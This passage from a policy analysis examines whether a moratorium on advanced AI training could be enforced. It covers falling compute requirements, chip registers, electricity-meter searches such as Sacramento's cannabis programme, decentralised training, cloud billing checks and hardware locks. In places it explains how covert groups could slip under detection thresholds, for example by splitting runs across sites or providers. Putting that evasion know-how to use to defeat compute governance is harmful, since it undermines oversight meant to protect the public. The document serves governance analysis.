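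In an open market, the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead. They usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them time to warn others and build defences before it spreads. A moratorium would remove that lead, because law-abiding developers would stop at the limit while the access effect continued for anyone who ignored it. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in technologies that reach a performance ceiling, where the leaders stall and smaller developers catch up. But developers who break the law could go past a legal limit, so a small group could be the first to reach an ability that nobody had studied.

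Cheaper hardware adds to the access effect. Performance per dollar for AI chips has grown by 49% per year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If growth continued at the average rate for ten years, the computing power of sixteen H100s would cost about $9,000 instead of about $500,000. That growth might not continue under a moratorium that also restricted chip production.

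Consumer hardware is much closer to running advanced models than to training them. The parameters of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold such a model, while a gaming card with 32 gigabytes could not. But a good gaming card can run a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, so the level of ability GPT-3 had in 2020 was available at home within five years.

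### An illustrative timetable

These trends allow a rough estimate of how long controls on large clusters might be enough. The timetable below is illustrative, not a forecast. It is based on a hypothetical dangerous capability that needs 10^27 FLOP of training compute today, about twice as much as Grok 4 took.

Suppose a group has sixteen H100s and is willing to run them for a year. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes 40% utilisation. The group gets 16 × 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. It needs 5,000 times as much. If the need falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after

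years = ln(C / K) / ln(r)

where C is the computation needed today and K is what the equipment performs in a year. For a threefold fall, that is ln(5,000) / ln(3) = 8.5 / 1.1, or about 8 years. The last column of the table does the same for a single consumer card that delivers 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3×10^21 in a year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis for the rate | 16 H100s | One consumer card |
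|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 4 years | 5 to 6 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1.5-fold | Small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues and of Patel and Han | 21 years | 31 years |
| 1.1-fold | Bottom of the published range | 89 years | 133 years |

A 20-year moratorium would end before the rack became dangerous in the two slower cases, though only just at 1.5-fold. In the two faster cases, both the rack and the single card would become dangerous well before it ended. The card has about a sixtieth of the rack's computing power, but if the computation needed falls threefold a year, the card becomes dangerous only about four years after the rack. A government that waited until racks were dangerous before planning for personal computers would have just those four years to build a far more intrusive system. Barnett doubts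 that it could succeed, and thinks control based on computing power would probably become infeasible once a single consumer card was enough.

The calculation assumes the group's equipment stays the same. If the group instead has a fixed budget and chips keep improving by 49% per year, r is multiplied by 1.49, and the waits for the rack shrink from 8 years to 6, from 21 to 11 and from 89 to 17. Better chips therefore matter most when methods improve slowly. A legal limit that counts H100-equivalents would stay equally strict as chips improved, but more people could afford to break it.

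These dates may be too early because they ignore some obstacles. A group would need skill and probably several attempts, and a single card would run short of memory, perhaps before it ran short of speed. The dates may also be too late, because they ignore that the group could start from a downloaded model. If that saved nine-tenths of the computation, the gap would close about 2 years sooner if the computation needed fell threefold a year, 6 years sooner at 1.5-fold and 24 years sooner at 1.1-fold.

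### What could move the dates

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous capability needs, or whether computation alone would produce it. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP within about five months of Grok 4. If the dangerous level is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27, the dates would be 2, 6 or 24 years later. A tenfold reduction in the computation needed would make them earlier by the same amounts.

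The past rate is also a poor guide to a world with a moratorium, because it came from a large and mostly open research effort that kept growing. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that staff numbers at leading AI companies have risen about 2.4-fold per year since late 2022. He estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though the uncertainty is wide and his figures mainly concern inference. If the effort stopped growing, each doubling would take longer than the last. In the simplest version of his model, ten years of constant effort would improve efficiency only about 11-fold, compared with nearly 10,000-fold at his estimate of the recent rate, 2.5-fold per year. All the rates in the timetable stay constant for decades, so they assume that research keeps accelerating. Restrictions on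 research would slow progress further, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

A limit on computing power might slow research even if research itself is not banned. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works best at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. In a hypothetical example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a method doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers barred from the larger run would not see the larger gain. But they would also have a strong incentive to get better at small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on computing power might lead to methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An illicit group would want those methods, so a moratorium could slow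 progress overall while speeding up the small-scale progress that undermines it.

Progress could also come in a jump. Gundlach and colleagues find long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of design, a pattern that a smooth yearly rate hides. Another invention worth as much as the transformer would bring the rack's date forward by about 2 years if the computation needed is falling threefold a year, 5 years if it is falling 1.5-fold, and 21 years if it is falling 1.1-fold. A jump would therefore do the most damage to a government's plans if they relied on the slow rates. Barnett classes both continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse.

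AI systems that do AI research could make the computation needed fall faster. Tadepalli finds that such research would keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip both grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, and his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell adds that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining the results could hold progress back.

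An illicit group with sixteen chips could run only a few AI models as researchers. The larger risk comes from the data centres that a moratorium leaves open for inference. If the permitted models were good enough at research, their users could find better training methods without starting a forbidden training run, and a small group would need only a copy of the results. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective in that case, so authorities would have to monitor what people ask permitted models to do.

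## Engineering estimates and police records: finding small clusters through chips and electricity

If the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold a year, sixteen H100s might be enough about eight years into a moratorium. Police would then have to find racks of that size, and the obvious leads are the chips and the electricity they use. Engineers have estimated what police could learn from these leads, but mostly for much larger sites. The best evidence on small sites comes from police searches for indoor cannabis farms, because a room full of grow lamps draws about as much power as a server or a rack of AI chips.

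### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Nearly every AI chip comes from the same few factories, while secret sites may be hard to spot and developers may learn to split one run across many of them. Authorities would first locate existing chips through owners' declarations and inspections, then make sure the chips stay where they are. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if owners let them in.

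The alternative to cameras is a chip that proves its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. This method could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in. It may also need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

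The draft treaty from MIRI would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would also require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban larger ones. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so someone could break both training rules with a rack they lawfully own. Inspectors who visited every monitored facility would never see it. Lowering the chip limit to one or two would close this gap, but many university departments and small firms would then have to register.

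A register also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to list certain chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls already do. That would probably leave out most gaming cards. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of these cards each year, and the cards might become dangerous just a few years after racks do.

The most detailed design for checking compliance, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. It describes six ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Three of them (security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use) monitor known chips, so they cannot reveal a rack that nobody has declared. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews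 with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a small project because fewer people know about it. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a data centre known to 200 people has a 2% chance of staying secret for the year (0.98^200), while a project known to five has a 90% chance. The five may also be friends and more loyal to each other, which would lower each person's chance of reporting it.

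Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state. They leave domestic rules and less capable offenders for later research, although many of the methods they describe would carry over.

### What satellites can see

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods because the images are less robust. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s gives off about 130 megawatts. If it covers 20 hectares, that is 650 watts per square metre, compared with the roughly 400 that the ground already radiates. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites record one value for each square of ground about 100 metres across. A small site with a single rack would add only 2 watts per square metre to its square, far too little to notice among roofs, roads and passing clouds.

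A thermal camera on an aircraft or in the street can detect the heat from a single building. But a 20-kilowatt cluster gives off about as much heat as an ordinary gas furnace on a cold day, so a warm house is weak evidence of illicit training. In the United States, police also need a warrant to point such a camera at a home.

### The electricity sum

The average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, which is a steady 1.2 kilowatts.

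| Operation | Power draw without cooling | Use per month | Equivalent in average US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | about 130 megawatts | 93 million kWh | 106,000 |
| 16 H100s | about 20 kilowatts | 14,900 kWh | 17 |
| 8 H100s | about 10 kilowatts | 7,400 kWh | 8 or 9 |
| Personal computer | under 1 kilowatt | under 730 kWh | less than 1 |

The data centre's electricity supplier is certain to notice it, but a grid operator could not pick out a single rack among the thousands of homes on the same lines. Only the meter at the property would show it. A server draws about as much power as a home car charger, but the charger runs for only a few hours at a time. A monthly bill is enough to tell them apart, because the server uses about 25 times the roughly 300 kWh needed by a car driven 1,000 miles a month.

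Electricity use is a reasonable way to look for racks in homes, because few households use 17 times the average. It is less useful for business premises, where such loads are common.

### What false alarms do to the result

A false alarm is a lawful person or site that a detection system wrongly flags. Suppose a country has 100 million electricity meters, and 100 of them supply an illegal cluster. Software examines every meter, catches 90% of the real clusters, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The share of alerts that are real is

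d·n / (d·n + f·(N − n))

where N is the number of meters, n the number of real clusters, d the detection rate and f the rate of wrong flags. The system produces 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add only ten true alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one lawful meter in 1.1 million.

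A determined government could still work through such a list. About 110 pairs of officers, a small part of a large country's police, could visit all 100,000 addresses within a year if each pair made four visits a day. The greater burden would fall on the roughly 1,100 innocent households visited for each cluster found. That is eleven times the number of innocent people Bostrom imagines the public would accept jailing for each real plotter, although a visit is much less serious than jail.

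More evidence could shorten the list before the police visit any addresses. Suppose a second test keeps 90% of the real clusters and only 1% of the false alarms, leaving 81 clusters and 1,000 false alarms. A third test of the same quality would leave 73 clusters and 10 false alarms. That would be an excellent list, but the police would have missed 27 of the 100 clusters.

This calculation assumes that each test wrongly flags different households, which is unlikely. Someone who mines cryptocurrency at home runs specialised processors day and night, so their electricity use, heat and hardware purchases would all look suspicious. Each test also requires officials to learn more about people who have done nothing wrong.

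| Extra evidence | How it narrows the list | What officials learn about lawful households |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly meter readings | Separate a constant load from one that follows daily life | When people sleep, wash and go away |
| Chip register | Clears owners who have declared a lawful use | Who owns which hardware |
| Letter asking for an explanation | Clears people with a good reason | Hobbies, businesses and illnesses |
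| Observation from the street | Finds unusual cooling equipment or heat | Visitors and routines |
| Entry and search | Shows which machines are present and what is on them | Almost everything |

Smuggled chips would not be in the chip register, so a match mostly identifies people who obeyed the law and registered. Police could therefore use the register to clear suspects but seldom to find them. Even a search may not establish an offence, because an officer who finds a server, unlike one who finds 200 cannabis plants, still has to read its files to learn whether the training on it was legal.

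### Sacramento: ten years of searching meters

The city of Sacramento, California, ran a search of this kind for about a decade, and a lawsuit has made many of the details public. In about 2014, a police captain arranged to receive data on heavy users from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity supplier with 650,000 customers. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), police wanted the data because, by the time anyone complained, the violent crime and electrical fires they associated with illegal growing would probably have already happened.

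The same filing describes the latest version of the procedure. About every three months, a civilian employee asked the utility to list every household in certain zip codes that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The utility sent names and addresses, and the employee removed those outside the city. The utility's analysts then searched the rest for loads that ran for 12 or 18 hours a day, because growers typically give young plants 18 hours of light and mature ones 12. Officers received the final list without the names.

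Households that used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a letter giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody responded, the police usually asked the utility for new data. Officers skipped the letter if a household used more than 8,000 kWh or if they had dealt with its occupants before. They looked at the house from outside and on online maps, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

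The city stresses that its officers received only monthly totals, never the detailed readings from smart meters. This protects residents less than it seems to, because the utility analyzed the detailed readings for the police and passed on its conclusions. The *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, is a summary of the requests agreed to by both the plaintiffs and the city. It shows that in June 2016 the utility sent police 222 addresses in four zip codes, all labelled as "growing". The officer who requested them had set the minimum at 5,000 kWh, but was willing to go lower if that would "capture more and still almost guarantee a grow".

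#### How the threshold moved

The minimum did go lower. Police asked for households above 7,000 kWh a month in 2014, mostly 5,000 in 2015 and 2016, and 4,000 or 5,000 in 2017. The city last changed it in 2022, to 2,800 kWh, about three times the use of an average American home. According to EFF, one of the utility's own analysts admitted to using 3,500 kWh in a month. Air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house can push a home's use above the minimum.

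The city explains that growers had adopted more efficient equipment, so the same crop needed less electricity. AI training poses the same problem more severely. The 2014 threshold equals the electricity used by between seven and eight H100s running constantly, and the current one equals that used by three, a 2.5-fold drop in about eight years. The computation needed to train a given AI model would fall by that much in ten months if it fell threefold a year, and in a little over two years if it fell 1.5-fold a year. Only at 1.1-fold a year, the bottom of the published range, would enforcers have as long to adjust as Sacramento, which was already flagging ordinary homes.

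#### How accurate the lists were

The utility gave police more than 33,000 tips, by EFF's count. The number of households was probably much smaller, though some reports describe the tips as 33,000 people, because police kept asking about the same areas. In one zip code, the utility listed 403 addresses in April 2018 and 369 about a month later, and many were presumably the same.

Nobody has published the share of tips that led to a cannabis farm. The city's best figure is that nearly 97% of its investigations of illegal growing began with the utility's data. That shows how much the police relied on the data, but it doesn't show how often a flagged household was guilty. Even if 97 of every 100 farms the police investigated had come from the utility's lists, the lists could also have contained thousands of innocent addresses.

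*A power utility is reporting suspected pot growers to cops* (Goodin, 2025) quotes a court filing in which EFF mentions a single list of more than 10,000 customers, at least 1.5% of everyone the Sacramento utility serves. Across 100 million meters, the same share would be 1.5 million addresses, fifteen times as many false alarms as in the example above. A threshold set for racks of sixteen chips could be several times higher than Sacramento's and would flag far fewer addresses, but one set for three chips would be about the same as Sacramento's.

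#### Who was wrongly suspected

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor with a spinal cord injury, charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs heating or air conditioning almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, Nguyen (2025) describes how two sheriff's deputies came to his gate in May 2020 and told him that his utility, SMUD, had reported high electricity use. When he refused to let them search without a warrant, one called him a liar and put a hand over his holstered gun. SMUD at first denied having shared his data, then admitted it a few days later. On a similar visit a few years before, deputies without a warrant had pushed past him and searched the house, but found nothing.

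The utility could not have cleared him from the meter readings alone. Someone would have had to know about his injury, so a more accurate system would have needed medical information about him.

Brian Decker's case is closer to AI. In 2020, deputies surrounded his home with guns drawn and made him walk out backwards in his underwear while the neighbours watched. Trained analysts at the utility had looked at detailed meter data and told the deputies that four or five grow lights were running there from 7pm to 7am. According to EFF, the electricity was powering computers that someone in the house was using to mine cryptocurrency.

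EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* reports that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners within two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent. It also reports that a police official removed the non-Asian names from one list before passing it on, and that an analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) denies that the utility cut its lists down to Asian-sounding names and argues that the plaintiffs have all but abandoned the discrimination claim. That denial does not answer the allegation about the police official. The utility points out that meter readings do not record race, but people chose which areas to search and which addresses to pursue.

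#### How the court ruled

The Asian American Liberation Network, a community group, and a local lawyer sued the city and the utility in September 2022, and Nguyen joined them. The police stopped sending requests in November 2024, before the Sacramento County Superior Court ordered an end to the programme. California law requires the utility to keep customers' data confidential, with narrow exceptions that include an ongoing investigation. The court held that regular requests for whole zip codes, with no report or other evidence of a particular crime, are not an investigation. It rejected a separate claim that the searches violated the state constitution. SMUD's *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026) shows that the two sides were arguing over legal costs by February 2026.

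The ruling would be a weak obstacle to a moratorium because it rests on a privacy statute, and legislators willing to ban advanced AI could also add an exception to that statute. Without an exception, police in California would need some reason to suspect a particular crime before asking for anyone's meter data, so they could not use the data to find suspects.

### Other places, other rules

Regulators in Maine considered a similar scheme in 2024. Versant Power, an electric utility, offered to tell police about customers whose consumption suggested a cannabis farm. Senator Susan Collins supported the idea and thought it could greatly help county sheriffs (ABC News, *Utility company's proposal to rat out hidden marijuana operations to police*). But a member of the regulator's staff pointed out that some lawful customers "just have astronomical usage". All three commissioners rejected the proposal,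 partly for that reason (ABC News, *Maine regulators reject utility proposal to report suspected marijuana grow operations*). Utilities there still release customer data only in response to a subpoena that a judge has vetted.

Police in Canada have more freedom once they suspect a particular home. In *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted evidence from a power company that had monitored one homeowner's electricity use at the request of police, who had no warrant (discussed in Seaman, 2011, *Is R v Gomboc really only about a homeowner's expectation of privacy*).

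Checking one suspect avoids most of the false-alarm problem. If an informant's tip is right one time in ten, and the meter test is as good as in the earlier example, a suspect the test flags is guilty 99% of the time. Electricity data is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion than for creating one. But this approach depends on tips, and illegal training would probably produce fewer of them than cannabis farming does, because neighbours can smell a cannabis farm and its owner has to sell the crop.

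### Chips that escaped export controls

A chip register would fail if enough chips never entered it. The closest thing to a test is the US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Smugglers have broken that ban on a large scale.

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for about 330 racks of sixteen chips each. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. Agents stopped two later shipments in that case, so enforcement sometimes works before the chips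 are gone.

Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The chips in the Texas and Florida cases together come to about 4% of that median. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 100,000 to 1 million H100s covers all chips smuggled so far and is just as uncertain.

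These numbers may overstate what a moratorium would miss. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but anyone in the United States may buy one and resell it within the country. Under a moratorium, governments could track each chip from the factory, and China would help enforce the rules instead of buying smuggled chips. But a register would have to start with millions of chips already in use, some of which have changed owners without a record. For every million H100s that should be in the register, missing 1% would leave 10,000 unregistered, enough for 625 racks.

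Searching meters would also work better if more chips were missing. The earlier example assumed 100 illegal clusters. If 140,000 missing chips were in racks of sixteen in one country, there would be 8,750 clusters, and the same software would produce nearly 7,900 true alerts alongside its 100,000 false ones. About 7% of the alerts would then be real, instead of 0.09%. Searching every meter therefore looks most defensible when thousands of groups are already breaking the law, but by then the moratorium would be close to failing, because any one of them might succeed.

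## Experiments and prototypes: watching networks and personal computers

Sales records and electricity meters lead police to a building, so they work best when all of a project's chips are in one place. Since 2023, researchers have trained larger and larger models on chips in different cities and countries, connected only by the internet. If a covert group did the same, keeping only a few chips at each address, authorities would have to monitor the traffic between the machines or what runs on them.

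### How separate sites can train one model

In an ordinary training run, each chip processes its own batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then average their results before any of them takes the next step. They do this several times a second, as the news site Transformer explains in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Data centres use links of up to 3.2 terabits per second for these exchanges, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, some 50,000 times less. At that speed, each exchange for a 671-billion-parameter model would take about eight days and the whole training run 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

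In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each site sends the others a summary, which is the total change in its copy over those steps.
4. The sites average the changes and apply the result to the shared model.

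In symbols, if site i ends the round with the model θᵢ and there are k sites, the new shared model is

θ_new = θ − α · (1/k) · Σ(θ − θᵢ)

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models. With 500 steps per round, the sites need to communicate only one five-hundredth as often.

They can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its summary into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072. This made the summary 146 times smaller, about 2 gigabytes instead of 290. The site kept whatever it left out and added it to later summaries, so small changes arrived late instead of being lost.

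Scher and Thiergart expect that two such savings of 100-fold each could probably be combined into a 10,000-fold saving. This weakens a proposal to enforce a moratorium by capping the speed of the links between groups of chips so that nobody can train a large model across them.

### What the largest runs achieved

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first model with 10 billion parameters that a group of contributors trained across the globe, using chips in five countries on three continents. Two runs in 2026 trained much larger models, Covenant-72B with 72 billion parameters and Orion-100B with 100 billion. Cruz reports on the Orion run in *Orion-100B* for Macrocosmos, the company that ran it.

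| Run | Parameters | Chips in use at once | Total computation | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6×10^22 FLOP | 83% to 96% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 160 B200s at 20 sites | 5×10^23 FLOP | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 7×10^20 FLOP | 82% |

The last column shows how little time the chips lost to communication. Covenant-72B's sites trained for 20 minutes between exchanges of summaries, which took 70 seconds. But training can be inefficient even when the chips are busy, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computation, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre. *SPICE*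 (2026), published in November, presents a method that limits the loss of quality as the number of sites grows by having each site exchange smaller updates with more partners.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training over the internet can produce a good model. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. However, Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and it dates from 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. They also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the startup Nous Research trained over the internet in 2025. It scored 24.2% on the same test, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats that run as proof that the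 method works and announces a move "from provability to performance".

Orion-100B is the least finished of the three. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days, when it had processed 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words), a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. A model of its size would normally need about 2 trillion, which would take seven years at the speed the run reached. It matters for enforcement because no site had to hold the whole model. Each chip held about a sixteenth of it and passed intermediate results to the next chip, and training still ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The 48 chips together had the computing power of about 15 H100s, slightly less than the rack in the earlier sections. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports successfully training a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on cheaper hardware, 16 separate cards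 with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

### How far this could grow

The largest training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4. Such runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects behind them can get enough chips to do so this decade. Based on two existing networks, it estimates that today's largest networks for decentralised training could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI training run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

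Both networks grew by letting strangers join, which an illegal project could hardly do. INTELLECT-1 had 30 contributors and a public dashboard. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants during the run, coordinated them on a public blockchain, and passed its summaries through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. If each participant had a 2% chance per year of reporting the project, as the previous section assumed, a project with 70 participants would have a 24% chance of staying secret for a year. Open networks would probably be among the first things a moratorium shut down.

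The harder case is one small group with several sites. Suppose it has ten racks of sixteen H100s instead of one. By Epoch AI's rule, splitting a run ten ways wastes about a third of the computation, so the group gets a little over six times as much useful work as from a single rack. In the earlier timetable, it could then train a dangerous model after 6 years instead of 8 if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and after 16 years instead of 21 if it falls 1.5-fold. Losing 2 to 5 years matters, but the difference between the two rates is larger, at 10 to 13 years. The group also has to get ten times as many chips, and each purchase is another chance for police to notice.

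### What sites and traffic would reveal

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community networks from runs that a large company spreads across several of its own data centres. The company's sites would still be large and easy to find, but a small group's sites might each fall below any per-building limit on chips, such as the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty. A typical Covenant-72B participant had eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above that limit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

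The remaining option is to monitor network traffic. INTELLECT-1's sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for one to seven minutes over an encrypted private network. An internet provider can see how much data crosses such a link, when, and between which addresses, but not what the data is. Backups and video uploads also send large encrypted files at regular times. For this reason, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers traffic monitoring weak and trusts chip tracking and whistleblowers more.

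Even a weak system would be intrusive. Nobody would know in advance which addresses mattered, so providers would have to keep records of which households exchange data with each other. Like electricity records, these would be most useful once police already had a suspect. If police raided one site, its traffic records might lead them to the others.

Governments could also try to stop decentralised training methods from improving. Scher suggests that a moratorium might ban research on them because such research would endanger verification. But the existing methods are already public, and companies such as Google and Meta study them for ordinary reasons, including reusing older chips and recovering from hardware failures.

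### Checks on rented chips

A group that rents chips from a cloud company doesn't have to buy or hide anything, but it needs an account. The company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours used gives an upper limit on the computation, so billing records are enough to rule out a large training run without inspecting the customer's work.

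Identity checks would make these records more useful. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Banks already make similar checks when they open accounts. But a customer can divide a training run among several providers, just as a money launderer can split a large deposit into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring". To detect it, providers would have to share their records or report to a central authority.

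The number of customers they would have to check depends on the compute threshold. Cruz puts the rental price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that price and 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP would cost around $190,000, and 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty requires approval, about $19,000. Many university groups and small companies spend that much on lawful work. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling and governments lowered the threshold to match, they would soon be examining customers who spend a few hundred dollars.

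#### Telling training from other work

A billing record shows how much a customer could have computed, but not whether the work was training. Inspectors could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but this would greatly invade the customer's privacy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) proposes a less intrusive method, in which software classifies a chip's work from nine readings taken once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the data moving in and out. The software does not read the program, the model or the text. The readings are available on every Nvidia graphics chip since the Pascal generation of 2016, and collecting them does not measurably slow the work. An earlier system called WAVE uses more detailed measurements and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

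Rahman and Tajdari argue that their result is a minimum, because a monitor with more information could only do better. Their argument is convincing for the kinds of work they tested, but less so for someone who deliberately disguises training, since a classifier that is accurate on honest customers may be much less accurate on dishonest ones. They are aware of the problem, and according to MIRI's summary, their paper also describes a way to build classifiers for disguised training.

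Even a perfect classifier would leave two other difficulties. First, small training runs would still be legal, so authorities would also need to track the total computation used. Second, some training now consists mostly of inference. To improve a model's reasoning, developers have it attempt many problems and then train it on the successful attempts. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet, used four times as much computation for the attempts as for the training. Most of the machines in such a run would be doing inference, so they would look like machines running a finished model.

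In a data centre, at least, the provider controls the equipment that takes the readings. At home, the suspect does.

### Chips that report their location

Monitoring home computers would require a mechanism the owner cannot easily switch off. The least intrusive proposal is a chip that reveals its location through the delay in its replies to distant servers, as described in the previous section.

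American politicians became interested in location verification because of chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it on export-controlled advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators see the location and condition of their chips. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia insists that its chips contain no kill switch or hidden means of access.

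The company has a commercial reason to say so. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned it to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it designed for China, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. A moratorium would need China's cooperation, and neither country is likely to accept a reporting system that only the other can inspect.

Location reports could help to find a hidden rack. If sixteen powerful chips reported their location as the same suburb and no company there had registered them, police would have a reason to look. The reports would be nearly useless for gaming cards, which are supposed to be in people's homes, because a card's location does not show what it is being used for.

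### Computers that run only approved programs

A stricter option is to build computers that block AI training. Many devices already restrict what they run. When an iPhone or a games console starts up, built-in code checks that the operating system carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and the operating system then checks each program in the same way. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures includes restricting chips to approved models, but only chips whose owners have declared them, so extending the restriction to every home computer would go much further.

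The closest precedent is digital rights management, the technology that film, music and game companies use to stop people from copying their products. Its record is poor. DVD encryption was supposed to limit discs to licensed players, but in 1999, within three years of the first sales in the United States, programmers released software that removed it. In 2018, when about 15 million Nintendo Switch consoles were already in use, researchers published a flaw in the console's chip. The flaw was in permanent memory, so Nintendo could fix it only in new consoles.

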